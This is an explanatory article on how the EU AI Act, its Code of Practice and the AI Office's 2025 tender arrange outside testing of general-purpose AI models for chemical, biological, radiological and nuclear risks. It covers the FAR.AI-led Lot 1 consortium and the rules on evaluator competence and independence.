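# Consortia that test AI models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under the EU AI Act

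## What EU law requires and who may test a model

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its rules concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the large, adaptable models on which many such products run, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A company that offers one of the most capable GPAI models in the EU must find out whether the model could cause large-scale harm and must reduce that risk. This includes the risk that the model makes a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack or accident easier or worse.

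Assessing CBRN risk takes expertise in pathogens, toxic chemicals or nuclear materials as well as in AI. Outside organisations do part of this work, some for the company that makes the model and others for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises GPAI models. Since early 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has led a consortium that holds the AI Office's contract for CBRN risk. What an outside tester may do, and whether a company must give it access to the model, depend on who engaged the tester and under which provision.

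### Which models carry the duty

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream products. The heaviest duties apply only to GPAI models with systemic risk, meaning a risk that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale, with serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

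Article 51 sets out two ways for a GPAI model to be classified as having systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) describes both while asking whether a protein-design model belongs in that class. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced GPAI models. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a warning, called a qualified alert, from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office. When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission considers the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, such as the model's size and the kinds of input and output it handles.

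Capabilities are hard to rank, so the law also uses training compute as a proxy. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs, the individual arithmetic steps of a computation). The provider, meaning the company or body that places the model on the EU market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may argue at the same time that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can amend the threshold as technology changes.

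### What the provider must do

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a model in the top class to evaluate it with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. As part of this evaluation, the provider must conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. The article also requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and intrusion.

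Article 55 does not mention weapons or list the subjects an assessment must cover. Its link to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks comes from recital 110 of the EU AI Act. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself. Recital 110 lists CBRN risks among those that international approaches had identified, particularly the ways a model can lower barriers to entry, including for weapons development. A provider that ignored CBRN risk in its Article 55 assessment would therefore have a hard time defending the omission.

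The timing of evaluations also comes from a recital. Under recital 114, providers should perform the necessary evaluations of a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", and adversarial testing should take place, as appropriate, "through internal or independent external testing". The "or" means that the Act itself lets a provider do all its CBRN testing with its own staff, so long as the testing is good enough.

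The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, left these provisions unchanged. It amends Articles 50 and 56 but not Articles 51 to 55, nor Articles 88 to 94 and 101, under which the Commission supervises GPAI providers and fines them. It also postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and changed much else, and some summaries could give the impression that it delayed the whole Act.

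### The Code of Practice and who has signed it

Article 55 is short, and a provider cannot tell from it what a sufficient CBRN evaluation looks like. The detail is in a voluntary document, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A group of independent experts, among them Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to GPAI models with systemic risk. ("The Code" below means this chapter.)

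Signing the Code gives a provider a recognised way to show compliance, but not immunity. The Code states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Before July 2026 the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that would have given the code general validity across the EU. The Omnibus removed that option by amending Article 56(6), and the Commission now assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its assessment. Recital 41 of the Omnibus explains the change on the grounds that codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat a provider as compliant until somebody shows otherwise. Under the Act a provider gains that presumption by following either a European harmonised standard, which is a technical specification from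 the EU's official standards bodies, or common specifications adopted by the Commission. Providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, as it did this Code on 1 August 2025.

The Commission published its first list of signatories that month. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole Code, while xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had announced in July that it would not sign. Anthropic is in regular contact with the AI Office because it has signed the Code, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown*.

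A provider that does not sign the Code has the same duties as one that does. Under Article 55(2) of the Act, it must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. In its July 2025 guidelines on GPAI models, the Commission suggested that a provider could do this through a gap analysis comparing its own measures with those in the Code, so the Code serves as a benchmark even for providers that have not signed it.

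The Code explicitly requires signatories to consider CBRN risk, which the Act leaves to interpretation. Signatories must work out for themselves which systemic risks their model might pose, but four are always compulsory: CBRN, loss of control over the model, offensive cyber capabilities, and harmful manipulation of people. The Code defines the CBRN risk as that of enabling attacks or accidents. This includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, so that more people could carry out an attack, and significantly increasing the impact that an attack could achieve. The definition covers every stage from the design and development of a weapon or material to its acquisition, release and use.

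Signatories also commit to a full risk assessment "at least before placing the model on the market", with lighter evaluations at set points during development and monitoring after release. They must settle the framework for this work at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Recital 114 refers to internal or external testing, but signatories commit to something closer to both. They agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to testing it themselves, unless it resembles a model already shown to be safe or a proper search finds no suitable evaluator.

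### Three routes for outside testing

The Code's commitment is only one of the ways an outsider can come to test a model for CBRN risk. The table compares the routes.

| Route | Who engages the evaluator | Legal basis | When | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluator | The provider | Article 55 and recital 114 of the Act; for signatories, the Code | Before release, and again when a new full assessment is due | The provider, which reports them to the AI Office in its Model Report |
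| AI Office contractor | The Commission, through a public tender | A service contract that supports the AI Office's tasks under the Act | During the contract, with no fixed link to a release | The AI Office |
| Independent expert | The Commission, by appointment | Article 92 of the Act | When the Commission opens a formal evaluation; possible since 2 August 2026 | The Commission |

The routes differ most in how much power the evaluator has to demand access. An external evaluator sees only what the provider agrees to show it. The provider also chooses and contracts the evaluator, so the evaluator's competence and independence are especially important on this route.

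The FAR.AI consortium works through the contractor route. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, FAR.AI will give the AI Office threat models, benchmarks for the risk scenarios it identifies, and assessments of frontier AI models. The contract is Lot 1 of a tender for "technical assistance". It binds the Commission and the consortium, but not providers such as OpenAI or Google. The consortium can therefore test models that are publicly available or that a provider chooses to open to it, but it gained no right to enter a laboratory or delay a release by winning the tender.

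Only *Article 92* of the EU AI Act provides a power to compel access to a model for testing. The AI Office may evaluate a model, after consulting the board of member-state representatives, if the provider gave insufficient answers to a request for information about compliance, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation on its behalf, and may demand access to the model through an application programming interface (API, which lets software send requests to the model) or by further technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses may be fined. The Commission could appoint a member of the consortium as an expert if it meets the criteria, but the appointment would be a separate legal act, and the member's work would be backed by the power to demand access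 only after that appointment.

The Omnibus has added Article 75a(7), which also lets the AI Office appoint independent external experts and auditors. This provision applies to AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, such as a chatbot whose provider also made the underlying model. Article 92 still governs evaluations of the model itself.

### What "pre-deployment" testing means here

In the AI industry, pre-deployment testing usually means testing before a model's public release. The corresponding deadline in EU law is the model's placing on the market, which is the first time a provider makes it available in the Union. Releasing the model outside the Union or using it only among a company's own staff does not count for this deadline. Signatories to the Code also commit to assess risks earlier, during development.

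The provider is responsible for testing the model before release. Nothing in Articles 51 to 55 requires the provider to wait for the Commission's permission, and it does not need a certificate from an outside evaluator. It tests the model, decides under its own criteria whether the risk is acceptable, reports to the AI Office, and releases the model. The Commission can object afterwards, and its powers extend to ordering a recall.

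Press descriptions of "mandatory technical audits" are therefore misleading. They combine an evaluation that is mandatory but may be internal, outside testing that companies commit to by signing a voluntary code, and a Commission evaluation that a provider cannot refuse but that the Commission is not obliged to carry out. The Act requires an accredited third party to assess certain high-risk AI systems, such as some biometric ones, before they go on sale, but it does not require an outside check before release for GPAI models. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office becomes responsible for the assessment of high-risk systems that fall under its supervision, and must entrust the work to accredited bodies.

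It is less clear whether the Commission could use Article 92 to gain access to a model before its release. The definition of a GPAI model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Read literally, this exclusion would put an unreleased model outside the Commission's powers, but that reading would fit poorly with a duty to evaluate the same model before release. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question authoritatively.

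### When the rules apply

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but there was no public enforcement for the first year. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu describes that year as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office, because requests for information, access to models and recalls would begin only on 2 August 2026. That date did not change, and after the Omnibus FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, told its members that the AI Office's full enforcement and investigation powers now apply. It also warned them not to treat the postponements elsewhere as a general slowdown.

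Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. A provider that released a model in September 2025 owed a full risk assessment from the first day, although for the first eleven months nobody could fine it for failing to do one. The Omnibus moved the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the GPAI dates.

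### The gap for specialised biological models

These rules apply only to GPAI models, and some of the models that biosecurity specialists worry about probably don't qualify. *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) distinguishes two risks. Language models mainly threaten to lower the barriers by giving more people the information and practical know-how they lack. Models trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, could make the worst possible outbreak worse. The Code's CBRN definition includes both risks, but the law's scope covers the first better.

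The obstacle is the Commission's guidelines of July 2025. Under the indicative test in paragraph 17, a model is a GPAI model if its training used more than 10^23 FLOPs and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. ESM3, a family of protein-design models from EvolutionaryScale, works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins and neither takes in nor produces human language. The guidelines' examples of out-of-scope models include models for playing chess and for modelling weather or physical systems, and ESM3 is more like these than like ChatGPT.

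The Act is more ambiguous. Qureshi and colleagues point to recital 98, under which a model with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and large-scale self-supervised training should count as general. ESM3 meets both criteria. They also note that Annex XIII lists biological sequences as an input and output type, which would be strange if the legislators meant to exclude such models. Recital 99 supports the opposite reading, because its examples of general models are those for text, audio, images and video. The guidelines resolved the ambiguity by excluding biological models. They do not bind the courts, but a company deciding whether to pay for a CBRN assessment will consult them first.

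Hopkins suggests two fixes to the AI Office. The Office could declare that protein and DNA sequences are "language" under paragraph 17. Or it could use paragraph 20, which covers a model that fails the indicative test but exceptionally displays significant generality, and specify what generality means within biology. The first fix looks strained. In paragraph 19 the Commission explained that it chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it mentioned speech, so it evidently had human language in mind. The second fix fits the text better, though the Office would have to argue that many tasks within one science amount to a "wide range of distinct tasks".

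Neither repair would by itself trigger a CBRN assessment. ESM3 was reportedly trained with about 10^24 FLOPs, a tenth of the threshold for presumed systemic risk, so the Commission would still have to designate it individually. The Commission can designate only GPAI models, so ESM3 would first have to qualify as one.

There is a further wrinkle in the numbers. Qureshi and colleagues attribute a figure of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOPs to the smallest ESM3 model, which has 1.4 billion parameters and which anyone can download. Hopkins attributes 10^24 to the largest, which has 98 billion and which users can reach only through the company's filtered API. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token (a token is one unit of training data). With the 771 billion tokens that Qureshi and colleagues report, the small model comes out at

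6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOPs,

and the large one at about 4.5 × 10^23. The rule is rough and assumes a single pass through the data, but it favours Hopkins by a wide margin. If she is right, the freely available version misses the 10^23 mark as well as the language test, and redefining "language" would bring in only the version that already has safety filters.

How much harm the gap does is open to dispute. Qureshi and colleagues judged that ESM3 could plausibly ease four of the seven steps between a person's intention and a biological attack, though they call that judgement subjective. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. The Code narrows the gap a little, because its signatories recognise that they should take account of other software with which their model may foreseeably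 be combined. A language model that can operate a protein-design tool for an unskilled user is clearly a GPAI model, and its provider has to consider what the two can do together, even if the maker of the tool has no duty to assess anything.

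## Assembling the consortium

The AI Office began looking for outside evaluators in late 2024, about eight months before the duties of GPAI providers took effect. On 13 December it held an online workshop on evaluating GPAI models with systemic risk. *European AI Office Seeks Expert Contributions for Workshop on General-Purpose AI Risks* (Werner, 2024) lists CBRN risk among the workshop's topics. Under the Office's *Call for evaluators* (2024), registered organisations and university research groups with experience evaluating general-purpose models could apply by submitting abstracts of papers they had already published. A member of PRISM Eval, a company that tests AI models, reposted the call on the forum LessWrong and noted that applicants also had to be based in Europe or have a European leader.

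More than 70 organisations took part, according to the European Commission's *EU's AI-kontor afholder workshop med fysisk fremmøde* (2025), the Danish version of its invitation to a second workshop, held in Brussels on 28 April 2025. By then the AI Office was referring to a Network of Evaluators, made up of research institutions, companies and public bodies. Much as in peer review for a scientific conference, organisations submitted recent evaluations to the second workshop, and independent reviewers judged them in advance against criteria for a proportionate assessment of systemic risk. At the workshop, reviewers and participants discussed whether the criteria were good.

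The Network's purpose has been vague from the start. *AI model providers see EU Commission build ‘network of evaluators’* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in March 2025 that the Commission might use the Network to shortlist "qualified" reviewers, whom AI companies or the Commission could then hire. Two months later, *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Network's peer reviews of external evaluations would inform an implementing act on how to conduct evaluations, that the Commission planned no more workshops, and that the reviews could deepen the companies' worries about confidentiality.

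No public shortlist seems to have come of it. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), an invitation to a further workshop, counts an individual or organisation as a member of the Network if they agreed to join while attending either of the first two events. Membership therefore does not certify competence, and in the summer of 2026 the AI Office was still asking experts what qualifications an external evaluator should have.

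### The tender

Besides a network that meets at workshops and can comment on criteria, the AI Office needed contractors to build and run tests. In April 2025 the Commission announced a tender for "technical assistance for AI safety" (EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032). The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* (2025) put its value at €9,080,000. The Digital Europe Programme, the EU's fund for digital technology, provides the money, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). The Commission published the call on 10 July and gave bidders six and a half weeks to respond, until 25 August.

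The tender has six lots, and an organisation could bid for any one of them. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), a LessWrong post by a procurement adviser, gives a budget for each lot.

| Lot | Subject | Budget according to SamuelK |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN risks | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control over the model | €1.8 million |
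| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software for testing models that act as agents, for example in a web browser | €1.08 million |

Lots 1 to 4 match the four risks that signatories of the Code of Practice must always assess. Lot 5 goes beyond that list, and Lot 6 supplies tools that the AI Office can use across all the risks.

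The budgets in the table add up to €9.08 million, the sum announced in April. But when the call opened in July, the tender aggregator licitatia.ro listed an estimated value of €9.33 million in *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). SamuelK posted his figures ten days later, but he may have taken them from the April announcement. If so, the Commission raised at least one lot by up to €250,000 in the meantime, and no public source shows which one.

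### What the contractors must deliver

The European Commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (2025), ties the contracts to enforcement by citing the AI Office's powers to monitor compliance (Article 89) and evaluate models (Article 92), and the Commission's power to request that a provider reduce a risk or restrict a model (Article 93). The five risk lots share the same six tasks, though the amount of work on each varies by lot.

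The first task is a series of risk modelling workshops that the contractor organises with the AI Office. They should produce a risk model, a set of risk scenarios (descriptions of how a person's intent could lead, with the model's help, to harm) and thresholds (levels of capability or risk that require a stated response). Everything later in the contract depends on this work, because a test score means little until somebody has decided which step towards an attack the test measures and what score would be worrying.

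The contractor must also develop new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission", and fit existing public tests into the risk framework. Public tests let the AI Office compare its results with published ones and save the cost of writing questions, but the questions may be in a model's training data, and a provider can prepare for them. Private tests avoid that problem, but outside scientists cannot check whether they measure what they are supposed to.

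The next items are a reference procedure for assessing risk with these tests and a template for reporting the assessment. Without them, scores from one model in 2026 and another in 2028 might not be comparable, particularly if different people ran the tests.

The contractor must be ready to run more complicated evaluations when the AI Office orders them. The notice's two examples are red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Because these services are "ad hoc and on demand", the notice does not specify how many there will be. The last task is to supplement the AI Office's own monitoring with regular briefings on new models, sources of risk, ways of eliciting a model's full abilities, mitigations and incidents.

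FAR.AI described its work under Lot 1 in similar terms, with two differences. The notice calls for new private tools, but *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes the team as synthesising "available evaluation work" and does not mention private tests. FAR.AI's newsletter *From Discovery to Deployment* (2026) adds the task of testing whether proposed safeguards reduce the risk, which is only implicit in the notice.

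### Who is in the Lot 1 consortium

The newsletter had already reported the award. It probably dates from January 2026, since it refers to a December conference as "last month". The full announcement followed on 2 February. The table lists the members and the expertise FAR.AI attributed to each.

| Organisation | Role | Expertise | CBRN fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Lead partner | AI safety research and red-teaming | None in particular |
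| SecureBio | Partner | Biological threat assessment | Biological |
| SaferAI | Partner | AI governance and risk modelling | None in particular |
| GovAI | Subcontractor | Threat modelling | None in particular |
| Nemesys Insights | Subcontractor | CBRN threats | All four |
| Equistamp | Subcontractor | Evaluation engineering, meaning the software that runs the tests | None in particular |

Partners and subcontractors differ in their liability. In a joint bid for an EU contract, the partners are normally jointly liable to the Commission for all the work. A subcontractor has an agreement only with the partners, who remain responsible for what it delivers. If Nemesys Insights dropped out, FAR.AI, SecureBio and SaferAI would still have to deliver any chemical and nuclear work the contract specifies.

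The status may also affect who can take part. A reader asked whether the tender was open to organisations outside the EU, and SamuelK answered that it depended on the country. He added that country-of-origin rules did not apply to subcontractors, who only had to pass checks for sanctions and grounds for exclusion. He was relying on a GPT model's summary of the tender documents, so his answer needs checking against the originals.

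SecureBio's share of the work is the best documented. SecureBio (2026) listed four areas in its announcement. It will bring in tests it has already built, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, and write custom ones where existing tests leave gaps. It will check the quality of the tests and carry out human baselining, which means giving human experts comparable tasks so that their scores can be compared with a model's. It will also build infrastructure so that the AI Office can run biological evaluations in the same way on each new model. SecureBio had previously won a contract for such evaluations from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

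Biology has a full partner with ready-made tests. Nothing comparable is public for the chemical, radiological and nuclear fields, where the announcements list only one subcontractor with expertise. The other members may well employ chemists or nuclear specialists whom the announcements leave out. Still, a team that starts with tests in one field will probably produce better evidence in that field first.

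### Price, duration and selection criteria

Neither the tender notice nor the winners' announcements give the value of the individual lots, the contract length or the selection criteria. Those terms belong in the detailed tender specifications and the award notice.

The price is the least certain detail because SamuelK's €1.8 million was a budget for Lot 1 before anyone had bid, and the consortium may have bid less.

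The evidence on duration is better, and all the risk contracts most likely last three years. SecureBio gave that figure. Technopolis Group, the consultancy that won the sociotechnical lot, reported in *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) a first meeting in January 2026 and an end date at the close of 2028. FAR.AI announced that its work would run "over the next three years", but its newsletter describes what the team will do "over the next year", most likely meaning the first of the three.

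If the budget and three-year duration are both correct, Lot 1 pays about €600,000 a year to six organisations. That averages €100,000 each, roughly the cost of one experienced specialist, and it has to cover workshops, new tests, briefings and any uplift studies the AI Office orders. A large uplift study, with dozens of participants working over weeks, could take a large part of a year's funding. Unless the AI Office has a separate budget for on-demand work, it will have to choose carefully which studies to order.

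The only public guidance on how the Commission chose is SamuelK's advice to bidders. He thought an organisation with fewer than 15 people needed a partner, one with 15 to 50 might manage alone, and one with more than 50 people that was more than three years old could bid by itself. He also thought every bidder needed at least one significant earlier project. These are rules of thumb from someone with a little over a year's experience in public procurement, and the Commission may have used quite different criteria.

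FAR.AI and SecureBio also haven't said which of their deliverables, if any, the Commission will publish. The private tests will stay unpublished by design. The Commission could publish the risk model, the thresholds and the reporting template, at least in outline, without much danger. Providers could use them to see what the AI Office considers a good assessment.

### Specialists or consultancies

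The Commission hired a different kind of team for cyber risk. Capgemini, a French IT consultancy, leads it with the consulting firm Wavestone and the Laboratoire National de Métrologie et d'Essais (LNE), France's national laboratory for measurement and testing (Hancock, 2026, *Capgemini soll EU-Projekt zu KI-Risiken führen*). Their tasks match those in the tender notice: modelling emerging risks, developing evaluation tools, designing compliance methods and carrying out assessments on demand.

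ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (2026) explains the reasoning behind this mix. Private firms can do penetration testing (paid, authorised attempts to break into a system) on an industrial scale, the laboratory contributes structured procedures for verifying results, and together they can update their methods faster than state bodies could alone. The laboratory, LNE, is useful because it specialises in repeatable measurement, and much of the difficulty in evaluating AI models lies in getting the same result twice. Lot 1 has no measurement laboratory, so it has to rely on SecureBio's quality checks and human baselines, and on Equistamp's engineering, to make its results repeatable.

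SamuelK complained that AI tenders routinely went to "the same standard consultants", who knew the paperwork well but had little idea of the issues, and so won by default. He had a motive for saying so, because his company helps organisations to bid and he was trying to persuade AI safety groups to apply. A group led by a non-profit founded in 2022 won Lot 1, which counts against his claim, or at least shows that the pattern can be broken.

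The sociotechnical lot falls somewhere in between. Its lead is Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy that had already helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice. Its partners are TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. A consultancy can evidently win the contract and bring in the specialists. The lots differ in who sets the direction and who answers to the Commission.

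Much of that difference probably comes from the subjects. Companies have paid for penetration tests for decades, so consultancies employ many people who can attack a computer system and write a report about it. The commercial market for judging whether a chatbot's advice would help someone make a pathogen is smaller. The people who can do it work in universities, defence laboratories and a handful of small organisations, and public buyers sometimes find only one candidate. Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement site, lists an October 2025 contract that went to SaferAI without competition "for technical reasons", with a single bid.

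For CBRN risk, a consortium led by specialists looks like the better choice, because subject knowledge is scarce and a consultancy would have had to hire it from the same few places. The drawback is dependence on a very small field. FAR.AI has red-teamed OpenAI's GPT-5, works with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and is also a subcontractor for red-teaming on Lot 4, so the regulator's advisers may have already worked on the companies' models, which can create conflicts of interest. Large consultancies face a similar problem because they have commercial clients. The AI For Developing Countries Forum, a non-profit quoted by ITPro about the cyber lot, thought success would depend on whether the audit methods were rigorous, transparent and "resilient to regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator does not end up serving the companies it supervises.

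### Buying expertise or building it

The UK has put more of this expertise inside government. AISI, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, runs its own tests. Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos, so OpenAi rides to the rescue* (2026) reports that by May 2026 AISI had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on cyber tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks and Mythos passed 68.6%. The EU had no access to Mythos at that point, though OpenAI had offered it GPT-5.5.

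Anthropic decided who could use Mythos, and a larger staff in Brussels would not by itself have changed that decision. A standing team may find it easier to earn a company's trust, since the same officials come back for each new model and work under the government's own security rules, but the episode does not show that this was the reason for Anthropic's decision.

The main argument for buying the testing rather than doing it in-house is staffing. To cover CBRN risk itself, the AI Office would need virologists, chemists, radiation and nuclear specialists, and engineers who can build tests, and it would have to keep them busy between major models. It would also have to compete for them with the companies it supervises. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament who helped to draft the Act, warned in 2025 that public authorities were losing technical experts to better-paying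 technology firms. He was talking about the member states, many of which he called "almost broke", but a small office in Brussels recruits from the same pool. Buying was not especially quick, however, as about nine months passed between the announcement of the tender and the start of the work.

The main objection to buying is that the Commission can lose the knowledge when the contract ends. The tender limits this risk somewhat, because the Commission keeps the private tests and should be able to reuse the reference procedure and the reporting template. But somebody in the AI Office has to understand them well enough to notice when a test is out of date or a contractor's conclusion doesn't follow from its results. The AI Office already has some of that skill. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), it was one of three members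 of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes that ran the agentic evaluations on cybersecurity. It can also turn to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, which had assembled a worldwide pool of experts to work out when a model counts as general-purpose and when it might pose a systemic risk (JRC, 2025). Neither the evaluations nor the experts' work involved CBRN testing.

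The UK's AISI also hires contractors, so its approach differs less from the AI Office's than it first appears. One of its contracts, listed on Find Tender as *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, brought in an outside partner for research and evaluations. But a government with its own testers can use contractors for extra staff and unusual skills, while the AI Office depends on them for more of the core work.

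That may change first in cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a planned call for a European evaluation capacity that would cover cybersecurity and start operating in 2027, with the aim of developing expertise within the EU. For CBRN risk, the AI Office's main known source of expertise is still the Lot 1 contract, which would end around the start of 2029 if its term is read as three years.

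## Checking that evaluators are competent and independent

Evaluators who test a model for CBRN risk must be able to tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds confident, and must be free to report results the provider won't like. The written rules for evaluators that a provider hires are fairly detailed about competence but contain little on independence. The rules for experts that the Commission appoints have more detail on independence than on competence.

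### Evaluators that a provider hires

Appendix 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model for each systemic risk. A qualified evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk, as well as technical skill and experience in evaluating models. It must also have information security protocols in place and agree to protect any commercially confidential information it needs to access.

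Appendix 3.4 adds indicative qualifications for each member of an evaluation team. A member can have a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience, have designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used, or have worked for three years in a directly relevant field. The team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, so a virologist who has never evaluated a language model can take part but shouldn't work alone.

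The Code treats CBRN as a single systemic risk, but CBRN covers four fields, and a virology team has no particular expertise in nuclear materials. Appendix 3.5 does not specify whether a provider needs outside experts in all four. Signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, to assess and reduce systemic risk. Under that interpretation, a provider whose risk scenarios include a chemical attack can't satisfy the appendix with a biology test alone.

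None of the conditions for being "qualified" tests for independence. Appendix 3.5 bars the provider from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of test runs without the evaluator's express permission, which gives the evaluator's work some protection. But it doesn't limit how much of an evaluator's income may come from the provider, and it has no rule about shares or job offers.

### When a provider may skip the outside test

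A provider can do without an external CBRN evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a Model Report delivered to the AI Office. The provider must know the reference model well, and is presumed to if it developed that model. For another company's model, the provider would need all the information that a full assessment requires, including the parameters. The provider must also have no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risk is unacceptable.

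The provider then compares the new model with the reference model. It must foresee no materially different CBRN scenario for the new model. The new model must not score higher on any relevant lightweight benchmark, except by a negligible margin or a minor gain that adds no material risk. The models must have no known differences in architecture, capabilities, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. If the provider is uncertain, for instance because the benchmarks are noisy, it must leave a wide enough safety margin.

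Suppose a provider released a flagship model in March after a full assessment and now plans a smaller, cheaper version. If the smaller model scores lower on every biology and chemistry benchmark and has the same filters, the provider can probably justify skipping the outside test. But if the smaller model can operate protein-design software and the flagship could not, the provider can't justify skipping it, because access to the software creates a scenario that nobody has assessed. A successor that clearly outscores the flagship on virology questions doesn't qualify for the exception either. The exception is therefore of little use for the most capable new models, which most need an outside test.

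The weak point is the choice of reference model, because a model that was on the market before July 2025 can qualify without ever having had an outside CBRN test. If a reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or carry out the parts of the assessment it skipped.

The other exception is for a provider that looked for a qualified evaluator but failed to appoint one. It must have searched early and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. Appendix 3.4 also gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Together these periods take at least eight weeks, so a provider with a fixed release date should open its call at least that far ahead, and earlier if it expects to negotiate.

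The Code doesn't list the evidence a provider needs to rely on this exception. At a minimum, the provider would want to keep the text and dates of the call, the names of the evaluators it contacted, and its reason for rejecting each applicant. Without those records, the AI Office couldn't tell a real shortage from an inadequate search. The case is harder when a provider finds a qualified evaluator but offers terms the evaluator refuses, such as a few days of access. The words "fail to appoint" might cover that case, but a provider has a poor reason to skip the test if its own terms caused the shortage.

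A provider that uses this exception must also treat the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If its own results put the model just below its CBRN threshold, that uncertainty could lead it to judge the risk unacceptable.

### The AI Office's scoring system

Appendix 3.5 has no measure of independence, but the AI Office has been working on one. On 15 July 2026 it presented proposed requirements for external evaluators at an online workshop. It had selected 20 organisations for their experience in evaluating models or their work on AI governance, and 19 took part. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, the Office wants to develop a system to score evaluators on qualification and independence, and to disclose at least parts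 of it.

The Office expects evaluators to have expertise in the relevant domain and skill in evaluating systemic risks. An evaluator is independent if the provider has no managerial, financial or operational influence over it. For example, a provider would have managerial influence if one of its executives sat on the evaluator's board, and could have financial influence if the evaluator earned most of its income from that provider. It could have operational influence if it picked the tests or edited the findings.

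Participants responded positively to the proposal but raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and managerial independence. The Office replied at the workshop and in a written report. The Office says the report gives its current views, which it may revise as the field develops.

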